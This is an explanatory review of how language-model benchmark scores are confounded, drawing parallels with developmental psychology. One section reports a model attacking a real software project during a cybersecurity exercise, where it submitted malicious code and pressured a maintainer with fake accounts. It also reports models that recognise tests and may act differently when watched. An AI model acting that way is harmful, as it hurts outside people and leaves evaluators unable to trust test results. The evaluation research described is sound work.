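Here A is a model's accuracy, C its pretraining compute and r the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until the logarithm of compute reaches cₑ and then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. The number of interest, θ, is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on the school maths benchmark GSM8K.

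The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, training each a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. To prepare the models for MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. These contained 30 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of each Pythia model's pretraining data. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems, or 200 million tokens. After three passes through this material, the newer models no longer had an advantage. The older models had improved far more from the fine-tuning, and many rose sharply from chance level.

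If preparation for the task caused the original gap, preparing only some models should reproduce it. The researchers tested this with older models only, leaving one group unchanged and fine-tuning copies of the same models for a single pass. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. Fine-tuning both groups removed the difference again.

| Comparison at equal compute | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
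|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, all fine-tuned | under 1 | under 1 |
| Older models, with and without fine-tuning | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, all fine-tuned | under 1 | under 1 |

The effect on comparisons between model families was just as large. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Pythia and Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing, so making Pythia larger appeared to have no benefit. After fine-tuning, the three families followed very similar curves. Comparisons of Pythia with newer families such as OLMo 2 have the same problem.

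Grouping the models by training language instead of release date gave almost the same result. Models trained on both English and Chinese text beat those trained mostly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning removed this gap too. The two groupings overlap only partly, since some of the bilingual models were old and some of the English ones were new. Release date and Chinese text may only be associated with whatever raised the scores, as age is in a study of children.

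### The same questions in another format

Fine-tuning changes the models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried changing the test. ARC is a benchmark of grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday situations. Researchers usually score both in the cloze format. The prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is whichever of the four options it rates as the most probable continuation. In MMLU's format, the prompt lists the four options and the model picks one.

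Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC or HellaSwag in the cloze format. When the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions closed these gaps as well. Converting MMLU to the cloze format shrank the gap there to less than a point. It seems that newer models did better on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple choice, and that they had little more knowledge than older models trained with the same compute.

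This is the most convincing evidence in the study, since nobody taught the models anything between the two tests. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), which followed a single training run, supports the same conclusion. It tested the model's knowledge of facts in several formats at many checkpoints. The model could complete sentences with the facts by 70,000 steps but could not use them in multiple choice until 99,000. It could not reliably judge whether statements were true until the last stage of pretraining. A researcher could easily mistake the order in which a model masters these formats for the order in which it learns facts.

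### How far the result goes

The maths result is harder to interpret than the MMLU one because the older models may have learned the maths from the 600,000 problems used for fine-tuning, much as a child may learn the material for a test from a course of lessons. Some of those problems come from MetaMathQA, whose makers generated its questions from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. That older models catch up after such training shows that they can learn this kind of maths quickly, but not that they could already do it and lacked only the right format. Scores still rose with compute after fine-tuning, and compute accounted for almost all the remaining variation.

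A finding of "no significant difference" also does not rule out a real one. In a related analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' advantage came from anything other than training on the test task. For GSM8K, the estimate was zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Within two standard errors, newer models could still be about 6 points worse or about 6 points better, and a 6-point advantage would be a third of the original gap. The MMLU estimate is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

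Newer models also started with a significant lead on five harder benchmarks, and fine-tuning reduced it on all five. The lead fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points on MATH and from 3.6 to 2.4 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and both remaining leads were significant. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, whereas most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Unsuitable fine-tuning material is therefore a plausible explanation for the remaining leads, but real progress could explain part of them.

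Controlling for compute may also hide some progress. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took similar amounts of compute to train and performed about equally well. The smaller model was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 29, close to the ratio of 20 that uses compute best. The smaller model should therefore have done worse, and the fact that it didn't suggests that Meta's data or methods had improved in some way that the equation does not capture.

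The models also all predate 2025, so they came before most of the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the test on 36 post-trained models from 2023 and 2024. Developers who train on more kinds of task have more ways to prepare a model for a benchmark, but the study cannot show how much of the progress since 2024 comes from such preparation.

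### Leaked test questions

Training on the test task is different from data leakage, in which actual test questions end up in the training text, so a model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. Leakage can also produce a cohort effect, because a benchmark published in 2021 cannot have leaked into a model trained in 2020.

Some researchers detect leaked test questions by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite two such studies, by Roberts and colleagues in 2023 and by Li and Flanigan in 2024. Both found that models often do better on material that was public when they were trained.

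This comparison uses a single model, so differences between generations cannot affect it. But scores could also drop after the cutoff because the questions became harder over time. That explanation is unlikely if a second model with a later cutoff shows a drop at its own cutoff and not at the first model's. The method cannot explain the gap between generations on MMLU and GSM8K, because almost all of the 56 models came out after both benchmarks were public. The experiments with ARC and HellaSwag are more informative. If newer models had memorised the questions, they would probably have had an advantage in the usual format too, but they had none.

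Developers can also search the training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A search for identical passages alone misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier work. Even when the training data contains no test questions, developers who keep checking their training choices against the same test gradually fit the model to it.

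None of these searches would detect ordinary training on the test task. Training on a hundred thousand new multiple-choice questions can raise a model's MMLU score even if none of them come from MMLU.

### Emergence at a different size

Preparation for a task also changes when an ability seems to emerge. For the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested these models repeatedly during fine-tuning and estimated this threshold each time.

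| Multiple-choice examples seen in fine-tuning | Compute at which MMLU scores start to rise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

By the end of fine-tuning, the threshold had fallen to a twenty-third of its original value, about the compute used to train the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Scores had also become more predictable. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after 64,000 examples. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on 320,000 examples lowered the threshold from 2.2 × 10²² operations to 1.3 × 10²¹. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) likewise found that more fine-tuning moves the threshold to smaller models.

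The scoring rule can also create apparent jumps, but it does not explain these shifts because the researchers used the same rule throughout. A threshold found by comparing models of different sizes therefore applies to one generation of models and its training data. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3 could do arithmetic only from 13 billion parameters, given the training OpenAI used in 2020. A later generation might need far fewer parameters, perhaps simply because its developers added arithmetic exercises to the training data.

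### Algorithmic progress

AI researchers have their own name for much of what psychologists would call a cohort effect. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute that developers need to reach a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which a model's position depends on how well it does and on how hard the benchmarks are. They then assumed that

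capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the training recipe.

Newer models usually have both more compute and better recipes, so comparing models from different years cannot easily separate the two effects. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* only within families, whose members share a recipe. They had enough data for three families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. In Schaie's terms, they used differences within cohorts to measure the effect of compute, and attributed the remaining differences between cohorts to the recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

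This figure is very uncertain. The factor is 4 with *k* from Llama 2 alone and 20 with *k* from Llama 3.1. Uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

The two studies measured different things, which partly explains how one could find a sixfold gain every year while the other found that newer models have no advantage once all models have had the same preparation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that "algorithmic progress" normally includes better data as well as better algorithms. If a developer adds multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text and the model reaches a given score with a sixth of the compute, the method used by Ho and colleagues records a sixfold gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would remove most or all of that gain by fine-tuning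 every model first.

Practice at multiple choice can't account for the whole sixfold gain, because many of the 38 benchmarks use other formats, such as research-level mathematics and programming tasks. Developers can prepare models for those too, and there is weak evidence, from a single test, that this matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a programming test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests that one reason may be that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such restrictions. The article also warns that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so researchers cannot tell from release dates which of these caused the acceleration.

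Progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to innovations that help more as training compute grows, and less than a tenth to improvements that work equally well at every scale. If so, two generations would differ little among small models and a lot among large ones. Ho and colleagues assume a constant *k*, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues a constant θ, so neither equation allows the difference to vary with scale. This possible dependence on scale is also a reason for caution about the tiny models in the experiment with old recipes and new data.

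### Compute that developers do not disclose

Comparing models at equal compute requires knowing how much compute each one took to train. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only models whose token counts were public, which excluded the leading commercial models, whose compute outsiders have to estimate.

Public estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier credited 60–95% of past gains to more compute and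 data, and 5–40% to new algorithms. The two statements cover different years and may also count the contribution of data differently.

Overestimating compute makes algorithmic progress look too slow if the error grows over time. Suppose outsiders estimate the compute of one year's models correctly but put the next year's at three times the true figure. If they calculate a sixfold gain in efficiency, the real gain was eighteenfold. If they overestimated both years by the same factor, the error would cancel out.

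OpenAI has published measurements that do not depend on knowing the compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the prediction loss of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same text, which came from its own code and was kept out of training. They calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

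The fixed text makes the generations easier to compare, but it is computer code, so a model trained on more code would probably predict it better even if it had improved at nothing else. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and that the published figures may not correct for this.

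The series also leaves out post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, so by that measure alone they would seem to belong to the same generation, although nearly three years separate them. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

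## Ability and test performance

People can have an ability and still fail a test of it, or pass the test without having the ability. Both possibilities matter a great deal in studies of development because children also get better at taking tests as they get older. If a six-year-old outscores a four-year-old, the older child may understand more or may only cope better with the questions. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between large and small language models, or new and old ones.

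### Counters and a naughty teddy

In Piaget's number conservation task, an experimenter lays out two rows of, say, six counters, with each counter opposite one in the other row. The child agrees that the rows have the same number. The experimenter then spreads out one row to make it longer and repeats the question. Children under about six usually reply that the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that they do not yet understand conservation, the principle that rearranging things does not change how many there are.

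James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected that the procedure misled many of these children. When an adult deliberately moves the counters and then repeats a question, a child may reasonably think that the adult wants a different answer. In *Conservation Accidents* (1974), they tested 80 children, mostly aged between four and six, on two versions of the task. The experimenter moved the counters in one version, and a "naughty" teddy bear came out of hiding and messed up a row in the other. Well under half of the children gave the right answer when the experimenter had moved the counters, compared with about two-thirds when the teddy had.

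Piaget's version and the teddy version seem to require the same understanding of number, so the adult's behaviour is a task demand, a difficulty unrelated to the ability the researcher wants to measure. Other task demands include having to remember several facts at once or hold back an obvious answer. Task demands can change when an ability seems to emerge. Researchers who used only Piaget's version would conclude that children begin to conserve number at a later age than researchers who used the teddy version would.

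### Harder formats cost smaller models more

In their 2024 study of language models, Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems means the test also requires reading comprehension. Earlier studies had found that models do better in some formats than in others. Hu and Frank asked whether a demanding format lowers the scores of less capable models more, as it seems to with young children. They compared two formats on each of four kinds of task.

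| Ability | Example | More demanding format | Less demanding format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a grid of digits that follows a rule | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of possible answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat? | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct answer and the intuitive one |
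| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the probability of the word |
| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Answer a question about which sentence is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the sentences |

Like the cloze format, the less demanding formats use the probabilities the model assigns to text, so the model doesn't have to interpret a question about grammar or pick a lettered option.

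Hu and Frank tested 13 base models from five families, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Most models did better in the less demanding formats, and the gap between formats tended to shrink as size increased. For three of the abilities, they measured the gap in log odds, where the odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Rises from 50% to 80% correct and from 90% to 97.3% both multiply the odds by four, so they count as equal on this scale. This keeps the gap from shrinking merely because the best models have little room to improve.

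The effect of size differed significantly between the two formats for analogical reasoning, word prediction and grammar, although only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). The difference was not significant for reflective reasoning, where larger models often preferred the intuitive wrong answer ($3 in the coat problem). In the two reasoning tasks, the gap between formats stayed about the same across the Pythia models. Hu and Frank speculate that this may be because Pythia was trained on much less text. On the grammar questions, both the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance at every size tested, so their gap had little room to shrink.

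Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on analogical reasoning and word prediction. The model did well in the less demanding formats earlier in training than in the more demanding ones. In word prediction, the directly measured probabilities soon levelled off, while those measured through a question kept rising. These results are better evidence about development than the comparison of models of different sizes, though they come from one training run and two tasks.

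Hu and Frank use a language model's size and training time as practical stand-ins for the resources that help it cope with task demands. They explicitly deny that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 represents a young child or that the 70-billion-parameter version represents an adult. The parallel is only that a lack of resources can hide an ability in both children and models, and a model's resources need not resemble a child's memory or attention.

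Later work suggests the gap is widespread. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared direct measurements of models' grammatical knowledge with their answers to questions in 101 languages. Models usually did better on the direct measure. Base models showed the gap too, so post-training cannot be its only cause.

### How a shrinking penalty can look like a new ability

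Suppose that researchers test the grammar of four models of increasing size using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. All four models usually assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The researchers then ask the models in words which sentence is correct. A model that can interpret the question is as accurate as it was when judged by its probabilities, while one that can't answers at random and is right half the time.

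| Hypothetical model | Correct by probabilities | Questions understood | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Second | 82% | 10% | 53% |
| Third | 84% | 60% | 70% |
| Largest | 86% | 95% | 84% |

The models' knowledge of grammar barely changed. They became better at answering questions about grammar, which is a different ability, though it may matter a great deal to their users. Anyone who saw only the last column would wrongly think that knowledge of grammar emerges in the third model. Testing a series of checkpoints from one model would not prevent this mistake, since four checkpoints could produce the same figures.

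Hu and Frank draw the same conclusion about emergent abilities in general. The model size at which an ability appears depends both on the test and on whether the model can handle the test's demands. Fine-tuning every model on the test format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, can reduce failures caused by those demands.

### When a model learns a fact depends on the question

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* tracked 230 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, during the training of OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) and OLMo 3.1 (32 billion parameters). The researchers tested each fact in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false. They counted a fact as acquired in a format once the right answer's probability, adjusted for chance, averaged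 above 0.6 across ten wordings.

The smaller model's delay of 29,000 steps between sentence completion and multiple choice could be due to a task demand. Perhaps it knew the facts but still had to learn how multiple choice works. The researchers therefore also checked individual facts, expecting a model that knew a fact in one format to know it in a second format too, once it could handle the second format for at least a quarter of all the facts. The smaller model did not in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, and the larger model did not in 50.3% of its cases. Changing the required probability to 0.4 or 0.8 gave figures between about a third and a half.

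These failures are less likely to come from general trouble with the format, because the model was already answering other questions in it. Such trouble is still possible, though, since a model that succeeds on only a quarter of the facts has hardly mastered the format.

The order of the formats also mattered. When the model could already produce a fact, for example by answering an open question, it could use the fact in another format by the expected step in 40–90% of cases, depending on the formats. When it could only select the right answer or judge a statement, this happened in 3–42% of cases. These figures exclude transfer to true-or-false questions, which the model learned to answer late. One likely reason for the difference is that recognising an answer requires less knowledge than producing it.

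The researchers then searched four other models for components that supported one fact in one format. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, switching off these components reduced accuracy on the intended fact and format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. The search favoured components specific to one format, so the result does not show how much of a fact's storage is shared across formats. But it does suggest that models do not rely on a single store of knowledge for every format. If so, researchers who report when a model learned a fact should also report the format they used to test it.

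### Measurement equivalence

Measurement equivalence, also called measurement invariance, means that a test score has the same meaning for everyone compared. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, explains that a test should reveal a difference between people only if they actually differ in what it measures. In symbols,

P(X = x | θ, G) = P(X = x | θ)

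Here X is the score, θ is the person's ability and G is the person's group. Among people of equal ability, the chance of getting any score x must not depend on their group. The groups can still differ in average ability. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Measurement Invariance* that comparisons over time need the same property as comparisons between groups.

Researchers can check individual questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of answering correctly because of their group. Suppose 100 native speakers of English and 100 learners have the same total score on a maths test. The groups do equally well on most questions, but 70 native speakers and only 45 learners correctly answer a question about a toll road. That question probably tests vocabulary as well as maths. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize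 Across Languages?* (2026) applies this check to translated benchmarks. It allows for some languages being harder overall, then looks for questions that become unusually hard or easy in translation.

Equivalence is harder to check between generations of models. Item-level checks usually need many test-takers, and a size series may contain only eight models. These checks also can't detect an advantage that affects every question equally. For example, if newer models have had more practice at multiple choice, they may do better on all of MMLU. Matching models by total score would then pair each newer model with an older one that knows more, and no single question would stand out. Changing the format of the whole test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with MMLU, is a better way to find such an advantage.

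*Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, concludes that researchers cannot assume measurement equivalence on MMLU between models fine-tuned to different degrees on different data. It adds that a model can get a higher average by doing better on legal questions even if it does much worse on chemistry questions. Researchers can still rank models by their scores on such a benchmark, but the ranking does not show that the models differ in one underlying ability.

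### When newer versions recognise a test

Equivalence can also fail because some models recognise a test and behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, encountered this problem while investigating an accident in its own work. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity exercise in July. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

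In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among later Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. These results seem to show rapid progress across versions in alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as intended.

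But the later models were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. A model that holds back because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

Suspicion can also bias the results in the opposite direction. If a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it expects no real harm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might attack less often if it believed the targets were real.

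Asking a model about its behaviour is not a reliable alternative. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the original incident and added to Mythos 5's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more of this evidence, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued its attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

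Anthropic also measures whether its models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the company's figures for four versions. The model showed signs of treating the situation as a test, and acting on this, in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Researchers could estimate the effect by giving each version pairs of scenarios that differ only in how obviously they are tests.

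### Passing without the ability

In February 2023, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski released the paper *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think, want or know. Kosinski tested models with false-belief stories. In one, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and a character reads the label without looking inside. Models from before 2022 solved almost none of the tasks. A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70%. A version from November 2022 solved 93%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds.

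Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman made small changes that altered the right answer. In one version, the bag was transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but the November 2022 model still answered that she would expect chocolate. In other versions, the character could not read the label or had heard from a trusted friend what was inside. A model that had learned only the usual pattern of these stories would pass the originals and fail the altered ones.

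Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. One objection is that the altered stories add task demands of their own. A model that can reason about beliefs might still fail to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. This could explain some of the failures, but probably not all of them, because the alterations involved quite different kinds of knowledge.

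Kosinski later used a much stricter test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). Each of the 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three control stories in which the character held a true belief, plus a reversed version of each story. A model had to get all eight stories right to pass a task. The November 2022 model, which had solved 93% of the original tasks, solved 20% of the new ones. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level earlier studies found in six-year-olds.

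The claim that GPT-3 performed like a nine-year-old has not held up. Ullman's results show the failures of a 2022 model and are not evidence of what models in 2026 can do. The dispute is still a good reason to use control stories, and false-belief scores can still depend on wording, as Rivière and colleagues found with OLMo 2.

A single test can underestimate one model's ability and overestimate another's. In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans*, James Strachan and colleagues (2024) used stories in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. GPT-4 did worse than people at recognising the speaker's ignorance, and Llama 2 did better. In follow-up tests, GPT-4 did well when asked which explanation was more likely, which suggested that it had drawn the right inference but did not commit to it in its original answers. Llama 2 seemed to have done well because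 it generally tended to say that speakers didn't know.

### When an easier test is a purer one

An easier format can remove an obstacle, but it can also let someone pass without the ability. In 1986, Chris Moore and Douglas Frye raised this objection to the naughty teddy study. They suspected that the teddy distracted some children, who said the number was the same because they had not noticed the change. In their own experiment, a counter was sometimes added or removed, so "the same" was the wrong answer. On these trials, children did worse with the teddy than with the usual procedure. Some of the correct answers in the original 1974 study may therefore have come from inattention.

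Control questions of this kind can show whether an easier format helps only those who have the ability. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used another kind of control to test whether 17 models understood emphasis. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" means that the teacher got nothing else, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" means that nobody else got a book. The models had to match the emphasis to the context, so Pasternak also tested them without the context. Larger models still tended to score slightly above chance, which shows that some answers could be guessed from the sentences alone. Scores were much higher with the context, so such guessing could not explain most of the success.

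Every model beat chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the sentences. Small models did worse when asked which sentence was better, in line with Hu and Frank's findings, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better. Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise words without being prompted to, so the probabilities partly reflect style. A question already contains the emphasis, so the model only has to compare the sentences. When Pasternak replaced capitals and italics with random symbols, accuracy fell proportionally more for the probabilities than for the questions, as this explanation predicts. Direct probabilities are therefore not always the purest measure. Pasternak adds that the two methods may test different abilities, a little like producing and understanding speech.

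The best format can also depend on the kind of question. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that 12 fine-tuned versions of a model all seemed to have lost some common sense, with a deficit of 3 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions but asked for only the letter of the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew their claim. The letter-only format was unsuitable for logic questions, on which the original model fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. This is probably because logic questions require working out, and a single-letter answer leaves no room for it.

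Whether a difficulty counts as a task demand depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Reading comprehension is a task demand in a test of arithmetic, but it is part of the ability to solve practical problems. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) separate these kinds of difficulty by rating questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover knowledge, and two cover extraneous difficulties: how unusual a question is and how much it contains. They also rate, separately, how hard the answer is to guess.

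A question made up of ten simple additions requires no more mathematical reasoning than one addition, but it gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time. Rating questions separately for reasoning and volume lets researchers check whether a larger model's advantage comes from questions that require more reasoning or only from longer ones.

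## Stages: Piaget's theory and its use on language models

Assigning a child to one of Piaget's stages is a claim about how the child thinks across many tasks, whereas a test score usually measures performance on one kind of task. According to Piaget, children who fail to conserve number think in a way that also affects how they sort objects, compare lengths and reason about quantities, so a few tests should predict how they will do on many others. If language models developed in stages, developers could learn a lot about a new model from a handful of questions. Some researchers have assigned stages or ages to models on this basis. By the late 1970s, though, many developmental psychologists doubted that even children have such broad stages, and their reasons also apply to models.

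### What a stage theory claims

Piaget divided childhood into four stages.

| Stage | Usual ages | Typical achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Birth to 2 | Knowing that a hidden object still exists |
| Preoperational | 2 to 7 | Using words and images to stand for things |
| Concrete operational | 7 to 12 | Conserving number and quantity |
| Formal operational | 12 onwards | Reasoning systematically about hypothetical cases |

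The ages at which children reach each stage matter least in Piaget's theory. He expected them to differ greatly between societies, and wrote in 1960 that children in New Guinea might understand Euclidean geometry much earlier or later than children in Geneva. But he expected the order to be the same everywhere, with no children grasping Euclidean ideas before topological ones (for example, whether a figure is open or closed).

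Piaget claimed that the stages come in a fixed order and that each brings a new way of thinking, not just greater speed or fewer mistakes. A four-year-old who compares two rows of counters by their length is using a different rule from an eight-year-old who reasons that the number is the same because nobody added or removed any. Piaget also claimed that one organisation of thought underlies many tasks. He held that children in the concrete operational stage can mentally undo a change, such as pouring water into a taller glass. This should help them with number, length and amount of liquid, so they should master all three at about the same age.

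The psychologist John Flavell argued in *Stage-Related Properties of Cognitive Development* (1971) that the change from one stage to the next can be qualitative but slow. He thought a typical ability keeps maturing after the stage in which it first appears has officially ended. How suddenly a model's score on one benchmark rises is therefore not evidence for or against a stage. To test for a stage, researchers need to check whether performance on many different tasks changes together.

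### Brainerd's objection

Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, argued that Piaget's stages describe children's behaviour but do not explain it. Brainerd distinguished the use of "stage" as an explanation from two other uses. As a metaphor, a stage is an image of growth that need not refer to anything measurable. As a description, it labels one segment of a continuous change. In Piaget's stages of number, for example, children at first cannot match the items in two rows one to one. Later they can, but they think the numbers differ once someone spreads out a row. Finally, they know that the numbers stay the same. Such divisions are useful but partly arbitrary, since another researcher could divide the same change at other points.

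The third use of stages is to explain behaviour, which requires much more. The theorist must describe behaviour that changes with age, name the causes that produce the change and make the behaviours occur together, and provide a way to measure those causes without relying on the behaviour. Otherwise the explanation is circular. Suppose a mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb, and a psychoanalyst replies that he is in the oral stage. If behaviour like thumb-sucking is the only evidence for the oral stage, she has learned nothing new. George Coghill's stages of movement in salamander embryos, published in 1929, meet the requirements because he linked them to changes in the nervous system, which a researcher can examine separately.

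The most important cause of development that Piaget named was equilibration, a process in which children's ways of thinking become unstable and give way to more stable ones. But nobody could measure equilibration apart from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Brainerd thought that saying a girl believes the longer row has more counters because she is in the preoperational stage only describes her answer without explaining it.

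Piaget also proposed several kinds of evidence that stages are real. Much of it came down to abilities appearing in a fixed order, which the construction of the tasks can sometimes guarantee. Piaget described each stage by a mathematical structure, and Brainerd objected that the same structure can turn up in tasks from different stages. In one of Piaget's problems, a snail crawls along a board while the board itself moves, and the child has to work out the combined movement. There are four possible operations: leave both movements alone, reverse the snail's, reverse the board's, or reverse both. Piaget assigned this structure to adolescence, when children first solve the problem. But two rows of counters, each of which can become longer or shorter, have the same structure, and much younger children conserve number. Thomas Berndt replied to Brainerd that these children only have to imagine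 undoing the change to one row, so they don't need all four operations.

Equilibration offered a better test. If stages are periods of stability, children should acquire new abilities in bursts, with little change in between. Brainerd accepted that such a pattern would suggest a common cause, even if nobody had identified it. The studies available in 1978 did not show this pattern. Some concrete operational skills appeared before the stage should have started, and most grew gradually during the primary school years. Others, such as understanding that a bunch of roses and tulips contains more flowers than roses, appeared only at the age expected for the next stage.

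### Replies to Brainerd

The journal published Brainerd's paper with commentaries, several of which rejected his demand that a stage be measured separately from the behaviour it explains. Robert Ennis pointed out that scientists used atoms and genes in explanations before they could measure either. Brainerd replied that a gene was always something more basic than the traits it explained, with properties that better instruments might one day detect. It was unclear what anyone could look for in a Piagetian stage apart from the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

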